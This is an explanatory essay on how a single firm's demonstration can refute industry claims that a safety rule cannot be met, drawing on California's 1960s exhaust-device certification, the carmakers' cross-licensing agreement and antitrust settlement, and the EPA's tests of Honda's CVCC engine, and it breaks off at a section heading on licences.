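# When One Firm Proves a Safety Rule Can Be Met: Cars, CFCs and AI

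## Why regulators need proof from inside an industry

An infeasibility claim is a statement by a company or an industry that it cannot meet a rule, or cannot meet it by the government's deadline. Carmakers made such claims about exhaust limits in the 1960s and 1970s, chemical companies about the phase-out of CFCs (ozone-damaging gases used in spray cans and refrigerators), and AI developers about safety laws from 2024 on. These claims are sometimes wholly or partly true, but officials often cannot tell because most of the information they need is in the companies' own laboratories and accounts. They therefore have much to gain from a feasibility demonstration, which is a working product, a test result or a public commitment showing that somebody can meet the rule.

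### What the firm knows

To write a rule, a regulator has to know how large the harm is, what causes it, what firms could do differently and what each option would cost. In *Seeking Truth for Power*, a study of how agencies get information from industries, Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson (2004) argue that firms know more than regulators about all of these. Manufacturers learn about risks from their own tests and from customers' complaints. They know even more about remedies, since they run the process that would have to change. Only they can say with much confidence what a product would cost under each version of the rule, or how long a new design takes to reach the production line. Officials need to know that lead time to set a fair deadline.

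An agency can try to find these things out for itself, but this is usually slow and expensive. In the 1990s, when the US Food and Drug Administration was building a case for regulating tobacco, its chemists tested tobacco, paper and filters hundreds of times for signs that manufacturers had added nicotine, but found nothing useful. The agency got further by tracking down people who had worked in the industry, one of whom confirmed that the technology to make nicotine-free tobacco existed. Legal compulsion also has limits. An agency can demand documents only where the legislature has given it the power, and it must know what to ask for. A company under hostile questioning also tends to answer only what it is asked.

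Firms also gain from making compliance look expensive. The legal scholar Barton Thompson, whom Coglianese and colleagues quote, observes that the regulated community holds the cost information and "has an incentive to overstate those costs". Evidence of what one firm can do may help a regulator justify a stricter rule for the whole industry, so firms share an interest in saying little. Some may prefer not to find out what they can do, because a company that discovers a cheap remedy will come under pressure to use it.

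The gloomy account may still be true, and the record of cost forecasts is less damning than critics of industry sometimes suggest. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared forecasts with later costs for 25 environmental and workplace-safety rules. The forecasts of total cost were too high for 12 rules and too low for 6. Most of these forecasts were not the companies' own, so the comparison does not show that companies exaggerated, and the forecasts were often too high because the forecasters had misjudged how much pollution the rule would remove. An official who cut every industry estimate by a third would therefore be guessing.

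### Rules that run ahead of the technology

A cautious government can avoid the problem by waiting until a technology has been shown to work. For a long time, European countries required new exhaust technology only after it had succeeded in the American market, according to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006).

The alternative is a technology-forcing standard, a rule that demands more than existing products achieve, so that firms must develop the means to comply. *Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) defines it as a standard that existing technology cannot meet. The National Research Council adds that somebody must have shown the needed technology to be feasible in an experiment or a pilot project, though it need not be ready for wide commercial use. Under that second definition, a regulator needs a demonstration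 of some kind before it can properly begin. Senator Edmund Muskie, the chief Senate sponsor of the 1970 amendments to the US Clean Air Act, was bolder. He accepted that Congress might require of industries "what seems to be impossible at the present time".

A regulator can set a level of performance and let firms choose how to meet it, or it can require them to perfect a specific unfinished technology. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007) point out in *Innovation and Technology Policy* that either approach requires officials to judge what an industry can invent before it has done so. If they underestimate this, the rule forces no innovation, and if they overestimate it, the technology may fail or cost more than anyone would have chosen to pay.

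The method is weakest when the deadline arrives and no firm complies. The government can then enforce the rule by stopping the industry from selling its product, or it can relax the rule. A large industry has little reason to fear the first option. In the D.C. Circuit's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a federal appeals court ruling on car exhausts, the judges acknowledged that the government had the legal power to shut down car production but wrote that it "would undoubtedly never be exercised", since about one American job in seven depended on making cars. Car companies could reach the same conclusion. Puller's *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (2006) says regulators are usually in this position, because they can seldom bind themselves to a standard and will want to soften it if the industry fails to innovate. ITIF's *When Does Environmental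 Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (2018), a think tank's review of the research, lists twelve conditions that favour innovation, including a credible threat of enforcement and higher authorities who are unlikely to make the regulator back down.

Relaxing a standard late also hurts the companies that prepared to meet it, which worried the D.C. Circuit. If one large manufacturer misses the deadline, the government will probably lower the standard to whatever that manufacturer can reach. By then, a competitor that took the rule seriously has paid to equip its factories for the stricter standard. Cars of the time also drove worse when their exhaust was cleaner, so the competitor would have had higher costs and a less attractive product. A firm that foresees this has a reason to hold back even if it could comply.

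Once one firm has publicly complied with a safety rule, enforcing the rule no longer has to stop all sales, because at least one seller has a legal product. How much this helps the government depends on what the rest of the industry meant when it said the rule could not be met.

### Four claims that sound alike

In an imaginary country, five companies sell 200,000 wood stoves a year at about $1,000 each. The government proposes that in three years every new stove must give off 80 per cent less smoke. The stove makers' association replies that this is impossible, which could mean any of four things.

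It could be a technical claim, that no stove can burn wood so cleanly and still heat a room. It could be a cost claim, that a ceramic filter would work but would raise the price to $1,600, so families would keep their old, dirtier stoves for another decade. This is a reasonable concern. The D.C. Circuit worried that drivers might keep old cars for the same reason, and that total pollution might even rise. It could be a scale claim, that the only kiln able to fire these filters makes 30,000 a year and a new kiln takes four years to build. Or it could be a competition claim, that any company fitting the filter on its own will lose its customers to the four that do not.

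Now the smallest of the five, which sells 8,000 stoves a year, brings one to the government's laboratory, and it passes. The association said that no such stove could exist, and there it stands. One working product is enough to refute the technical claim, provided that the test resembles real use. (A stove that passes on its first day with dry birch may clog by February, and the association's engineers will be quick to say so.)

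A stove that passes the test proves much less about cost than about whether the standard can be met. Its maker may have built it by hand, or may be selling it at a loss to get attention. It may also be easier to cut emissions from a small stove than from the big ones most people buy. To answer the claim that compliance costs too much, the company would have to show its books or, better, sell the stove for a few winters at a price that covers its expenses.

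One firm's proof barely weakens the claim about scale. Somebody still has to supply the other 192,000 stoves, and the kiln's capacity has not grown. In American law, this problem arose under the "basic demand" test, which required enough compliant cars to meet general demand for new cars. The D.C. Circuit was inclined to think that buyers could accept fewer models and a narrower choice of engines. But it wanted the regulator to establish whether the industry could retool in time to build enough compliant cars, and tests of a single clean car could not settle that.

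Unlike the other claims, the competition claim is hardly affected by the demonstration. The small company may lose customers if it alone fits the filter. But once a rule requires all five companies to fit it, none can undercut the others by leaving it off. The risk of losing customers is therefore a reason for a company not to act alone, and it supports regulation more than it counts against it. It remains an objection to a rule only where some sellers escape the rule, such as importers or makers in the next country, or where compliance costs one company far more than another.

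US officials ask similar questions when they set efficiency standards for household appliances. Under the procedure in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, the Department of Energy first discards any technology that appears in neither a commercial product nor a commercially viable prototype. Such a prototype is enough to pass this test, but the technology still has to pass others. The department next discards anything manufacturers could not mass-produce on the scale the market needs by the compliance date. It cannot base a standard on a design whose savings would take longer than the product's typical lifetime to repay the extra price. It also drops a proprietary technology if that is the only way to reach a given level of efficiency, because a rule based on it could give its owner a monopoly. This concern differs from the stove makers' complaint about being undercut,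 but it is also a competition problem, and a successful demonstration can create it. If the small company had patented the only filter that works, its four rivals could fairly object to a rule that made them buy it. According to the department's *Energy Conservation Program* (2026), a proposal to revise the procedure, the underlying statute requires the department to weigh any lessening of competition that the Attorney General expects from a standard.

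### Who does the showing

It also matters who brings the stove to the laboratory, because a statement against the speaker's own interest carries more weight than one that serves it. A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much more.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the smoke rule can be met. If stove makers always say "impossible" when it can't be met, and nine times in ten when it can, hearing them say so should lower the official's estimate only to about 47 per cent. Now suppose one maker, which would have to pay for filters like the others, says the rule can be met. If makers in that position say this one time in ten when it is true and one time in a hundred when it is false, the official's estimate should rise from 50 per cent to about 91. The kiln's owner, who earns money on every filter, might say the same thing nine times in ten when it is true and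 six times in ten when it is false. That testimony should raise the estimate from 50 per cent to only 60.

Courts reason in much the same way. When the car companies argued that a technology had to be finished before the regulator could count it as available, the D.C. Circuit answered partly by citing manufacturers' own engineers, who had admitted that improvement could continue during the two years of preparation for production.

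A direct rival is in many ways the ideal witness, because it makes the same product for the same customers and its costs are a fair guide to everyone's. But it may also stand to gain from a rule that hurts its competitors more. Coglianese and colleagues point out that a rule adding ten dollars to one firm's cost per unit and twenty to its competitors' can leave that firm better off, unless customers respond to the higher prices by buying much less. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. A rival with that motive may still be telling the truth about its own stove, and a laboratory can check. Its assurances about how easily the other four firms could follow deserve more suspicion.

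Suppliers have a more obvious motive, since a rule would create their market. Yet the kiln's owner may be the only person who knows how fast filter production could grow, and so the only one who can properly answer the claim about scale. An outsider, such as a university workshop or a campaign group, has no sales to lose and no trade association to fear. It can settle the technical question as well as anybody. But it has no factory, so it can say little about cost or scale, and the industry will reply that a stove built in a workshop is not a product.

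An admission that a rule can be met is hardest to dispute when it comes from the dominant firm. If the company that sells 110,000 of the 200,000 stoves announces that it will meet the rule, its commitment covers more than half the market, and officials can assume that it has looked at its own costs. Such a company usually has the most to lose from a new rule, which makes its admission more believable. But it may also have waited until it owned the best filter. In that case the admission is true but self-serving, and the smaller makers have a stronger claim about competition.

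Any firm that breaks ranks with its industry can suffer for it. A former executive of a large American retailer told Coglianese and colleagues that after the company cooperated with regulators, trade association leaders attacked it and competitors tried to delay some of its new construction. A company that speaks up despite this risk either expects to gain from the rule or has strong grounds for what it says, and an official will want to know which.

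Two questions apply, then, to any demonstration of this kind. Which of the four claims did it answer? And did the rule then hold?

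## California's exhaust devices and the carmakers' agreement, 1953–1969

In the earliest clear case of a feasibility demonstration, the proof came from companies that made things like mufflers, chemicals and machinery, not cars. They wanted to sell exhaust controls to carmakers, who were in no hurry to buy them. A California law required the carmakers to control exhaust once the suppliers had shown it could be done. The carmakers had talked of needing seven to ten years, but they met the state's limits on most new cars in a little over two.

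Los Angeles lies between mountains and the sea, and a layer of warm air above it often traps traffic fumes. In the early 1950s Arie Haagen-Smit, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, worked out that the city's smog forms when sunlight acts on nitrogen oxides and hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel), both of which cars emit. US Justice Department lawyers who later investigated the carmakers wrote in a confidential memorandum that the industry had denied any part in air pollution until his theory won general acceptance. The memorandum appears in the appendix to the Senate Subcommittee on Air and Water Pollution's *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973), a volume of hearings. According to the memorandum, experts of the time thought that half or more of a car's pollution came from the exhaust, about a quarter from the crankcase (the housing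 around the crankshaft), and the rest from evaporating fuel.

### A law with a trigger

California's legislature created the Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Board (MVPCB) in 1960. According to EBSCO's *Congress Passes the Motor Vehicle Air Pollution Control Act*, the board could certify smog controls and require carmakers to install them in new vehicles. The Air Pollution Foundation (1961), a body set up in 1953 to hasten the end of smog, took some credit for convincing legislators that the state needed such a law.

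California required exhaust controls on new cars only after devices had been shown to work. The state's Department of Public Health set the exhaust limits at 275 parts per million of hydrocarbons and 1.5 per cent carbon monoxide. A company with a device could then apply to the board for a certificate. A state laboratory in Los Angeles measured the exhaust of cars fitted with the device, and the board's staff also looked at durability, servicing and cost. The second certificate activated the law, and about a year later new cars sold in the state had to carry an approved system. A carmaker could buy a certified device or win approval for its own system, and the board had to exempt any type of vehicle for which no system was available.

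The board's papers confirm that certification brought the limits into force. In March 1964 the board warned each carmaker that it was testing four devices, and that certifying two of them would automatically make the limits binding on 1966 models. In a report that August, included in the MVPCB's *Resolutions Index*, a committee recommended looser testing rules "now that the law is activated".

Under this arrangement, devices became compulsory only after two had been certified, so officials did not have to guess whether the requirement could be met, as they normally must when setting a technology-forcing standard. The arrangement also gave the carmakers a shared interest in keeping the number of certified devices below two, since any carmaker that certified its own system would have helped trigger the requirement for the whole industry. An independent supplier had the opposite interest, because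 it had almost no customers until devices were required.

### Four certificates

On 17 June 1964 the board certified four systems, all from outside the car industry. The carmakers later reprinted the resolutions in a court filing, *Separate Appendix to Defendants' Supplemental Memorandum* (General Motors et al., 1971).

| Makers | Type | Applied | Certified for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arvin Industries and Universal Oil Products | Catalytic converter | February 1961 | New cars from the 1966 models on |
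| American Machine and Foundry and Chromalloy | Afterburner | March 1961 | 1962 and later models, including used cars |
| W. R. Grace and Norris-Thermador | Catalytic converter | May 1961 | New cars from the 1966 models on |
| Walker Manufacturing and American Cyanamid | Catalytic converter | September 1961 | New cars from the 1966 models on |

A catalytic converter is a device in the exhaust pipe that turns pollutants into less harmful gases. Each of the three catalytic converters had a pump to supply it with air. The afterburner burned the pollutants with a flame. One car that a laboratory tested in those years gave off 620 parts per million of hydrocarbons and 4.65 per cent carbon monoxide without controls. To meet the limits, it would have had to lose more than half of the hydrocarbons and two-thirds of the carbon monoxide.

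The certificates resolved the technical claim but left practical questions open. The board's staff recommended the afterburner although its makers had no adequate data on its life beyond 12,000 miles, no full servicing plan beyond the first year and no settled figure for its cost to motorists. The staff wrote that approval relied heavily on the makers and the car companies to scale up production and adapt the device to different models. Price became a problem for used cars, for which the state set a ceiling of $65 including installation. Louis Fuller, who ran Los Angeles County's air pollution agency, recalled in 1966 that the approved device would have cost around $85 to $90. Norris-Thermador apparently had one for $65, but wanted assurance about the legislature's plans before spending millions on production.

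J. B. Askew, the board's chairman in 1964, later told a grand jury that the board itself had not been satisfied with the catalytic devices, but had approved them and so forced the industry to install its own systems. The certificates were therefore partly a finding of fact and partly a threat, because they gave carmakers who disliked the outsiders' devices a strong reason to produce something better.

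### The carmakers change their date

In July 1963 board officials visiting Detroit heard that the industry's solution to the smog problem was probably seven to ten years away. On 10 March 1964, the day before a board meeting, the Automobile Manufacturers Association (AMA), the industry's trade body, announced that its target was the 1967 models. That month an AMA official wrote of "holding the line" until then. Ford's executives had already told their staff to be ready one model year earlier. A Ford document gives both dates and recommends that "the 1967 goal remain our public posture". The Senate Subcommittee on Air and Water Pollution reprinted the document as part of the memorandum.

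The carmakers held that position until the board approved the outsiders' devices. Eight weeks later, on 12 August 1964, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors told the board that they would meet the limits on most 1966 models. None of them bought one of the outsiders' devices. Chrysler used a leaner fuel mixture and changed the ignition timing, so that less fuel left the engine unburned. The other three pumped air into the hot exhaust as it left the cylinders to burn off more of the pollutants. The board approved Chrysler's system in November 1964 and the others in July 1965.

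The contrast between the two dates makes the case against the carmakers look slightly stronger than it is. The estimate of seven to ten years may have been for solving the smog problem, which was a bigger task than meeting the 1966 limits. The Ford document is harder to excuse because it shows the company preparing for one date while the industry announced another.

Part of the industry's case proved correct. The board exempted about 2 per cent of 1966 vehicles because it could find "no practical engineering method" to control them. John Caplan, who headed the fuels and lubricants department at General Motors, accepted in an internal note of December 1965 that the certificates had moved the industry's date from 1967 to 1966, but said this had worked only because the board exempted many combinations of engine and transmission. The carmakers were also right that their own systems did a better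 job than the outsiders' catalytic devices, as Askew testified. In September 1965 the board restricted the outsiders' certificates. A new state law had ruled out compulsory maintenance, and the board doubted that the devices would meet the limits after a year's driving without it.

The rule held, but the companies that had made it possible sold almost nothing. A manager at the Ethyl Corporation, which was working on its own device, had foreseen this in May 1964. He reasoned that if the carmakers had their own systems ready for 1967, no supplier would tool up for a market that might last one year. An outsider would have had good reason to hesitate before entering such a contest again.

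### An agreement to share

Any of the carmakers could have supplied the proof, and the Justice Department's lawyers believed that none had because the companies had agreed not to compete. In 1954 the AMA's directors told the industry's engineers to look into smog, then decided that the companies would work on it together rather than compete. On 1 July 1955 the companies entered into a cross-licensing agreement that gave each of them free use of the others' patents on emission devices. A company that acquired rights from an outside inventor had to help the others obtain them on the same terms. An inventor who approached one carmaker was normally expected to let an AMA committee assess the device for all of them.

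The lawyers alleged that, alongside the contract, the companies had an understanding that none would seek publicity for a solution on its own and that all would announce and install devices on the same date. An American Motors executive told a would-be supplier in 1960 that "no one company will attempt to take competitive advantage of any solution".

A company that must share its patents, publicity and starting date with competitors has little to gain by being first and, as the lawyers pointed out, little to lose by being slow. In 1959 General Motors found that a valve long used to keep dirt out of military engines also dealt with crankcase fumes. The agreement did not yet cover crankcase devices, so the company could have introduced the valve on its own and advertised it. Instead the carmakers widened the agreement and fitted the valve to their 1961 models in California, but not to most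 cars elsewhere until the 1963 models. A Cadillac engineer wrote in September 1961 that nothing prevented an earlier change, but that there would be less trouble without one.

Chrysler came closest to breaking with the other carmakers. A manager at the chemical company Du Pont once asked Charles Heinen, who ran Chrysler's emissions work, why Chrysler did not seek a California certificate for its system. Heinen replied forcefully that the rest of the industry would punish Chrysler if it did. Chrysler did apply, in July 1963, and early in 1964 it began delivering cars with the system to Los Angeles County, about 1,000 in all. The county decided to buy only Chryslers wherever it could. That February, Ford's president, Arjay Miller, wrote on a report, "I think Chrysler is playing us as suckers." According to the same report, Chrysler's managers were sorry that things had gone so far in Los Angeles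 and were looking for a way to back off. Chrysler then joined the others in announcing the 1967 target.

Chrysler, a direct rival of the other carmakers, had a working system on a thousand cars. The agreement did not prevent Chrysler from developing the system, but it removed most of the company's reason to use it to compete with the others. An agreement among rivals can thus deprive regulators of the firm that would otherwise show that a rule is feasible, and leave them to look for proof among outsiders.

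It is uncertain how much faster the industry would have moved without the agreement. Few motorists would pay extra for clean exhaust, and an engineer at Ford told one inventor's employee that if General Motors and Chrysler did not control their exhaust, "we can do nothing and be competitive". This reasoning, which is the competition claim, would have held with or without the agreement. But Los Angeles County's order suggests that at least one large buyer was ready to reward a company that went first.

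### The companies' answer and the settlement

The memorandum gives the prosecutors' side of the story, but they did not accept every accusation. They found too little evidence that the carmakers had agreed to boycott the outsiders' devices, because the carmakers' own systems compared well on simplicity, performance and cost. They also checked a rumour that General Motors had bought more valves from the supplier TRW in return for slow work on smog controls, but the sales figures did not support it.

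The companies had made their public case for cooperation at the start. James Zeder, a Chrysler vice president, said in 1955 that when the public interest was at stake, firms could sometimes reach a solution sooner by sharing knowledge than by competing. The argument was reasonable, because shared patents let every company use a good idea at once. In 1971, when the State of Washington and others were suing the carmakers in the Supreme Court, General Motors et al. gave the Court the resolutions in which California's board had thanked the four companies for their research, their technical help and the crankcase valves they had fitted voluntarily. They also included the board's later restrictions on the outsiders' devices. Caplan was less confident in his internal note. He thought the industry could easily refute the charge that it had done too little research, but he admitted that it would be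 difficult to answer the charge that it used its findings only under pressure from legislators and the public.

The lawyers had recommended criminal charges, but on 10 January 1969 the department filed a civil antitrust suit against the AMA and the four companies. It ended on 29 October with a consent decree, a settlement that a judge enters as a court order. The judge heard no testimony and made no findings about who was right, and the companies admitted nothing. The memorandum became public only because Phillip Burton, a California congressman who had wanted an open trial, put it in the *Congressional Record* in 1971.

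The decree required the carmakers to leave the cross-licensing agreement within 120 days and to license the patents they had shared under it, free of charge, to anyone who asked. They could no longer agree to delay a device or to keep quiet about their research. For ten years, they also could not file a joint statement with a regulator about whether any of them could meet an emission standard, or meet it by a given date, unless the agency had authorised one in writing. The D.C. Circuit counted the lawsuit itself as part of the background to the Clean Air Act of 1970. The ban on joint statements was in force during the fight over that Act, so each company had to make its own claim about what it could do.

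## Honda's CVCC engine and what the tests showed, 1965–1973

The Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 were much stricter than California's earlier rules. Cars of the 1975 model year had to emit 90 per cent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than 1970 cars, and a similar cut in nitrogen oxides was due a year later. The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set the 1975 limits at 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons, 3.4 of carbon monoxide and 3.1 of nitrogen oxides per mile. The big American companies argued that they could not meet these limits in time. In December 1972 the EPA tested three cars with a new engine from Honda, a Japanese motorcycle company that had been making cars for only nine years. The cars met all three limits without a catalytic converter, the device most other companies were relying on.

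### How the engine works

In an ordinary petrol engine, a piston moves down a cylinder to draw in a mixture of air and fuel, then moves up to compress it. A spark plug lights the mixture, and the hot gas pushes the piston down again. Petrol needs about 14.7 parts of air to one of fuel to burn completely. Engineers call a mixture with more fuel than that "rich" and one with less "lean". According to Honda's company history *Introducing the CVCC*, engines of the time usually ran a little rich because lean mixtures burned unsteadily.

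A rich mixture is short of oxygen, so some of the carbon in the fuel burns only partly and leaves the engine as carbon monoxide. Some fuel, especially near the cool cylinder walls, does not burn at all and leaves as hydrocarbons. Nitrogen oxides form when a very hot flame makes the nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine. Burning the fuel hotter to reduce carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons therefore tends to produce more nitrogen oxides.

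A lean mixture avoids this conflict, because it has oxygen to spare and burns at a lower temperature, but it is hard to light with a spark. Honda's engineers lit it with a flame instead. Their engine, the CVCC (for "compound vortex controlled combustion"), has a second, much smaller chamber around each spark plug, with its own valve and fuel supply. *Honda Motor Company's CVCC Engine* (Abernathy and Ronan, 1980), a case study for the US Department of Transportation, describes the cycle. As the piston goes down, a very rich mixture, only about 5 per cent of the total, enters the small chamber and a lean one fills the cylinder. The piston then rises and pushes any rich mixture that has leaked out back into the small chamber. The spark lights the rich mixture, which burns quickly and sends a jet of flame into the cylinder that ignites the lean mixture.

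The lean mixture burns slowly while the piston travels down. It never gets hot enough to make much nitrogen oxide, but it stays warm for longer than in an ordinary engine, so the carbon monoxide and remaining fuel have time to burn. *Research and Development of the Honda CVCC Engine* (Honda engineers Date, Yagi, Ishizuya and colleagues, 1974) presented the design as a way to reduce all three pollutants at once and save fuel. Hydrocarbons were the hardest to reduce. In the first tests on cars they were still slightly above the 1975 limit, and the engineers lowered them partly by redesigning the exhaust pipes to hold their heat, so that leftover fuel kept burning on its way out.

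### Why a small newcomer tried

The idea behind Honda's engine was about fifty years old. The British engineer Harry Ricardo had worked on it in the 1920s, and in the late 1950s Soviet engineers built a similar engine, with a small chamber and an extra valve. Ford was running a related design in a laboratory in 1960. Detroit's carmakers knew the principle, but Honda had stronger reasons to turn it into a product.

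In 1968 Honda made under 9 per cent of Japan's motor vehicles, while Toyota and Nissan each made more than 20 per cent. Abernathy and Ronan argue that Honda could not catch up by offering more models and needed an important invention to survive. Its founder, Soichiro Honda, told his engineers that emission control was a chance to be "at the starting line with our competitors". The United States was also Honda's largest foreign market. The Detroit carmakers' agreement of 1955 had removed most of their reward for being first with a clean car, but Honda was not a party to it, and its aim in the project was to be first.

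In the summer of 1965 Shizuo Yagi, who ran the engine-performance group, formed a team of ten to follow American pollution rules. The next year he toured 23 research sites in the United States, and Honda then set up a laboratory with about thirty people. They could measure carbon monoxide but had no instruments for the other two pollutants. They tried converters, but at that time these were designed for factory chimneys and wore out or burned up on a car. They also tried lighting a lean mixture with stronger or multiple sparks. The small chamber first showed promise in the winter of 1969–70, in a converted diesel engine.

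According to Abernathy and Ronan, about 560 people eventually worked on some part of the engine, and Honda spent $50 million on it in four years. Honda's later account, *The CVCC Engine*, gives a lower figure of more than a hundred people, for environmental research from the end of 1970.

On 12 February 1971 Soichiro Honda announced that his company expected to meet the 1975 limits and would start production in 1973. The engine was still in research, but he told the engineers that the company would go bankrupt if he waited for them to call it perfect. The evidence then came from engines on a test bench, and no car met the limits until the spring of 1972, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Potential of Spark-Ignition Internal-Combustion Engines Passing Emission Certification for 1975 and 1976*. A regulator who relied on the announcement would have been trusting a forecast by a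 company that had a lot to gain if it came true.

### Three cars in Ann Arbor

Honda showed the finished engine to the press on 11 October 1972, and the EPA asked for cars to test. The agency's laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan, tested three from 7 to 14 December. Two had already covered 15,000 miles and the third 50,000, the distance over which the law required a car to stay within the limits. Honda had put the 2-litre engines in Nissan Sunny bodies because it did not yet make a car big enough for them, and its staff used sandbags to increase the weight.

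The EPA published its findings that month in a short report, Austin's *Evaluation of three Honda compound vortex controlled combustion (CVCC) powered vehicles* (1972). Abernathy and Ronan give the emissions as 0.21 grams per mile of hydrocarbons and 1.96 of carbon monoxide at low mileage, and 0.26 and 2.57 at high mileage. Even at high mileage, hydrocarbons were more than a third below the limit and carbon monoxide about a quarter below. No petrol car without exhaust treatment had previously done as well in the agency's tests.

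Three prototypes are a small sample, but Honda had also given the National Academy of Sciences results from its own tests of 54 cars at low mileage, all of which met the 1975 limits. Emissions from these cars typically varied by 10 to 15 per cent around the average, against about 30 per cent for conventional production cars. This variation matters because a company whose cars average just under a limit will build many that exceed it. Honda's cars were a trial batch, however, and full production might well have widened the spread.

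In endurance tests, Honda ran three cars to 50,000 miles, and they passed every emissions check, made every 4,000 miles. But Honda fitted two of them with an improved version of the engine before they finished, so the committee estimated what those two would have emitted without the change. The estimates were still within the limits. The third car covered the distance on rollers in a laboratory.

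None of these cars had belonged to a customer. The National Academy of Sciences warned in *Potential of Spark-Ignition Internal-Combustion Engines for Meeting Standards in Use*, another part of its report, that the official endurance test was gentler than ordinary driving in several ways. 1970-model cars in California exceeded the state's limits by 10 to 60 per cent after an average of 32,000 miles. The committee worried most about catalytic converters, because overheating or traces of lead in petrol could ruin them. Honda's engine had no converter, so the warning applied less strongly to it.

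The American companies' converters were performing better than the companies' public statements might suggest. Thirty General Motors development cars averaged 0.34 grams of hydrocarbons and 2.3 of carbon monoxide at 4,000 miles, and the seven that had reached 24,000 miles were still just within the limits. The committee thought it highly probable that most manufacturers could pass the 1975 test if they could replace the catalyst once, use very clean fuel and average the results of similar cars. Honda's cars needed none of these allowances, which made them strong evidence against the technical claim about the 1975 limits, at least for small cars.

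The tests did not settle whether the engine could meet the 1976 limit for nitrogen oxides, which was to fall to 0.4 grams per mile. Honda's best car came close, averaging 0.43 over three tests, but it was only one car at low mileage, tested without the endurance run. Ford's claim in January 1973 that the engine would probably miss the limit was therefore reasonable.

Like the rest of the industry, Honda had asked for a one-year postponement of the 1975 limits. After its cars passed, it told the EPA it no longer wanted one, as Time's *Honda Comes Clean* reported.

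### Mazda's rotary engine

A second Japanese company, Toyo Kogyo, the maker of Mazda cars, met the limits in a different way. Its rotary engine has a three-sided rotor spinning inside a chamber instead of pistons moving up and down. Without controls, a rotary engine emits two to five times as many hydrocarbons as a piston engine of the same power, but its exhaust is very hot. So Toyo Kogyo ran the engine rich and added a thermal reactor, a chamber next to the engine where leftover fuel and carbon monoxide burn before they reach the exhaust pipe.

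In grams per mile, the two companies' results compare as follows:

| Cars | Tested by | Miles driven | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *1975 limit* | | | *0.41* | *3.4* | *3.1* |
| Honda prototypes | EPA | Low mileage | 0.21 | 1.96 | 0.81 |
| Honda prototypes | EPA | High mileage | 0.26 | 2.57 | 0.98 |
| 25 Honda cars, early version | Honda | Low mileage | 0.23 | 2.41 | 0.95 |
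| Toyo Kogyo rotary | Toyo Kogyo | 4,000 | 0.32 | 3.1 | 0.83 |
| Toyo Kogyo rotary | Toyo Kogyo | 50,000 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 0.87 |

The Mazda figures are closer to the limits and rest on less evidence. The National Academy of Sciences knew of one car that had completed 50,000 miles and another that had reached 28,000. General Motors, which was developing its own rotary engine, could not match Mazda's figures. In 72 tests with a thermal reactor, its cars averaged 0.60 grams of hydrocarbons and 5.0 of carbon monoxide.

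The rotary engine with its reactor also used about 30 per cent more fuel than a comparable piston engine, so a carmaker could accept that Mazda had met the limits and still object to the cost. But Mazda had shown a second way to meet them. Even if Honda's engine had turned out to have a hidden fault, Mazda's result would still have been evidence against the claim that the limits were technically impossible to meet.

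### The Chevrolet Impala

Detroit's main reply was that Honda's engine suited only small cars. Ford made this point in a January 1973 letter to the National Academy of Sciences, noting that all the performance data came from light vehicles. Its engineers did not think the method would work in the big eight-cylinder engines (V-8s) of American cars. The objection was serious because an American V-8 had cylinders at least four inches across, compared with less than three in the Honda, and its valves were arranged differently.

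Engineers at Ford and General Motors also said that the engine used 25 per cent more fuel and produced 25 per cent less power than a conventional one. An EPA official at first agreed that a car with the engine burned about 20 per cent more fuel than others of its weight, but pointed out that it was also more powerful, and that the difference largely disappeared between cars of equal power. The National Academy of Sciences found fuel economy essentially unchanged and the loss of power slight. From 1974 to 1977 the Civic with this engine came top in the EPA's mileage ratings, though its very low weight must have helped.

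Honda responded to the point about size by converting American cars, starting with the Chevrolet Vega, a General Motors model with a 2.3-litre engine. In Honda's tests, one unconverted Vega emitted 2.13 grams of hydrocarbons and 10.6 grams of carbon monoxide per mile. Converted Vegas emitted 0.26 grams of hydrocarbons and 2.6 to 2.9 grams of carbon monoxide. But the Vega was itself a compact car, so these results were only weak evidence about larger cars.

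The Impala was a harder test than Honda's own small car because it weighed about 5,000 pounds for test purposes, against 2,000. Honda bought a 1973 model, flew it to Japan, rebuilt its 5.7-litre V-8 with new cylinder heads and carburettors, and sent it to Ann Arbor. The agency published its report, *An evaluation of a 350 CID Compound Vortex Controlled Combustion*, in October 1973. Abernathy and Ronan say that emissions were below the federal limits and that the car used slightly less fuel than before. It had no catalytic converter, no air pump and no system for feeding exhaust gas back into the engine.

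During the tests, the small carburettor that fed the chambers around the spark plugs flooded, letting in too much fuel, according to Curbside Classic, a car history website. This may have been just the sort of fault to expect in a part made for a single car. A production model would have needed a fix, because the engine depends on getting the two mixtures right.

The Impala results disproved the claim that a large V-8 could not use the CVCC method. They could not show how such an engine would behave after 50,000 miles or whether a factory could make a million of them alike, and they revealed little about cost. The National Academy of Sciences estimated that a CVCC V-8 would cost only $60 more to make than an ordinary one, but Ford expected to spend $160 million on converting a single line of large engines. These figures could both be right, because $160 million spread over several million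 cars is little per car. But Ford would have to spend the money before it sold the first car, and the retooling would take time. The Impala results also came too late to affect the decision on the 1975 limits, which the EPA had already postponed by a year.

According to a popular story, General Motors' chairman, Richard Gerstenberg, said that the design might work on "some little toy motorcycle engine" but not on his company's cars, and Soichiro Honda had the Impala converted in reply. The car website Curbside Classic prints the remark without saying where or when Gerstenberg made it, and another site, BangShift, tells much the same story. Abernathy and Ronan, who collected Detroit's objections largely from newspapers and magazines of the time, do not mention it. Without a source from 1973, the remark is hearsay. Ford's letter is much better evidence of what Detroit thought.

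It also fits poorly with what General Motors was doing. In May 1973 its president, Edward Cole, disclosed that the company had expressed interest in ordering 400,000 CVCC engines for its 1975 cars. Honda replied that it had neither the "interest nor capacity" to supply them. Honda had built only about 240,000 passenger cars in 1972. It had shown that the emissions standards could be met, but it could not have equipped even one large rival, so the others would have had to build the engine themselves.

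### Who bought licences

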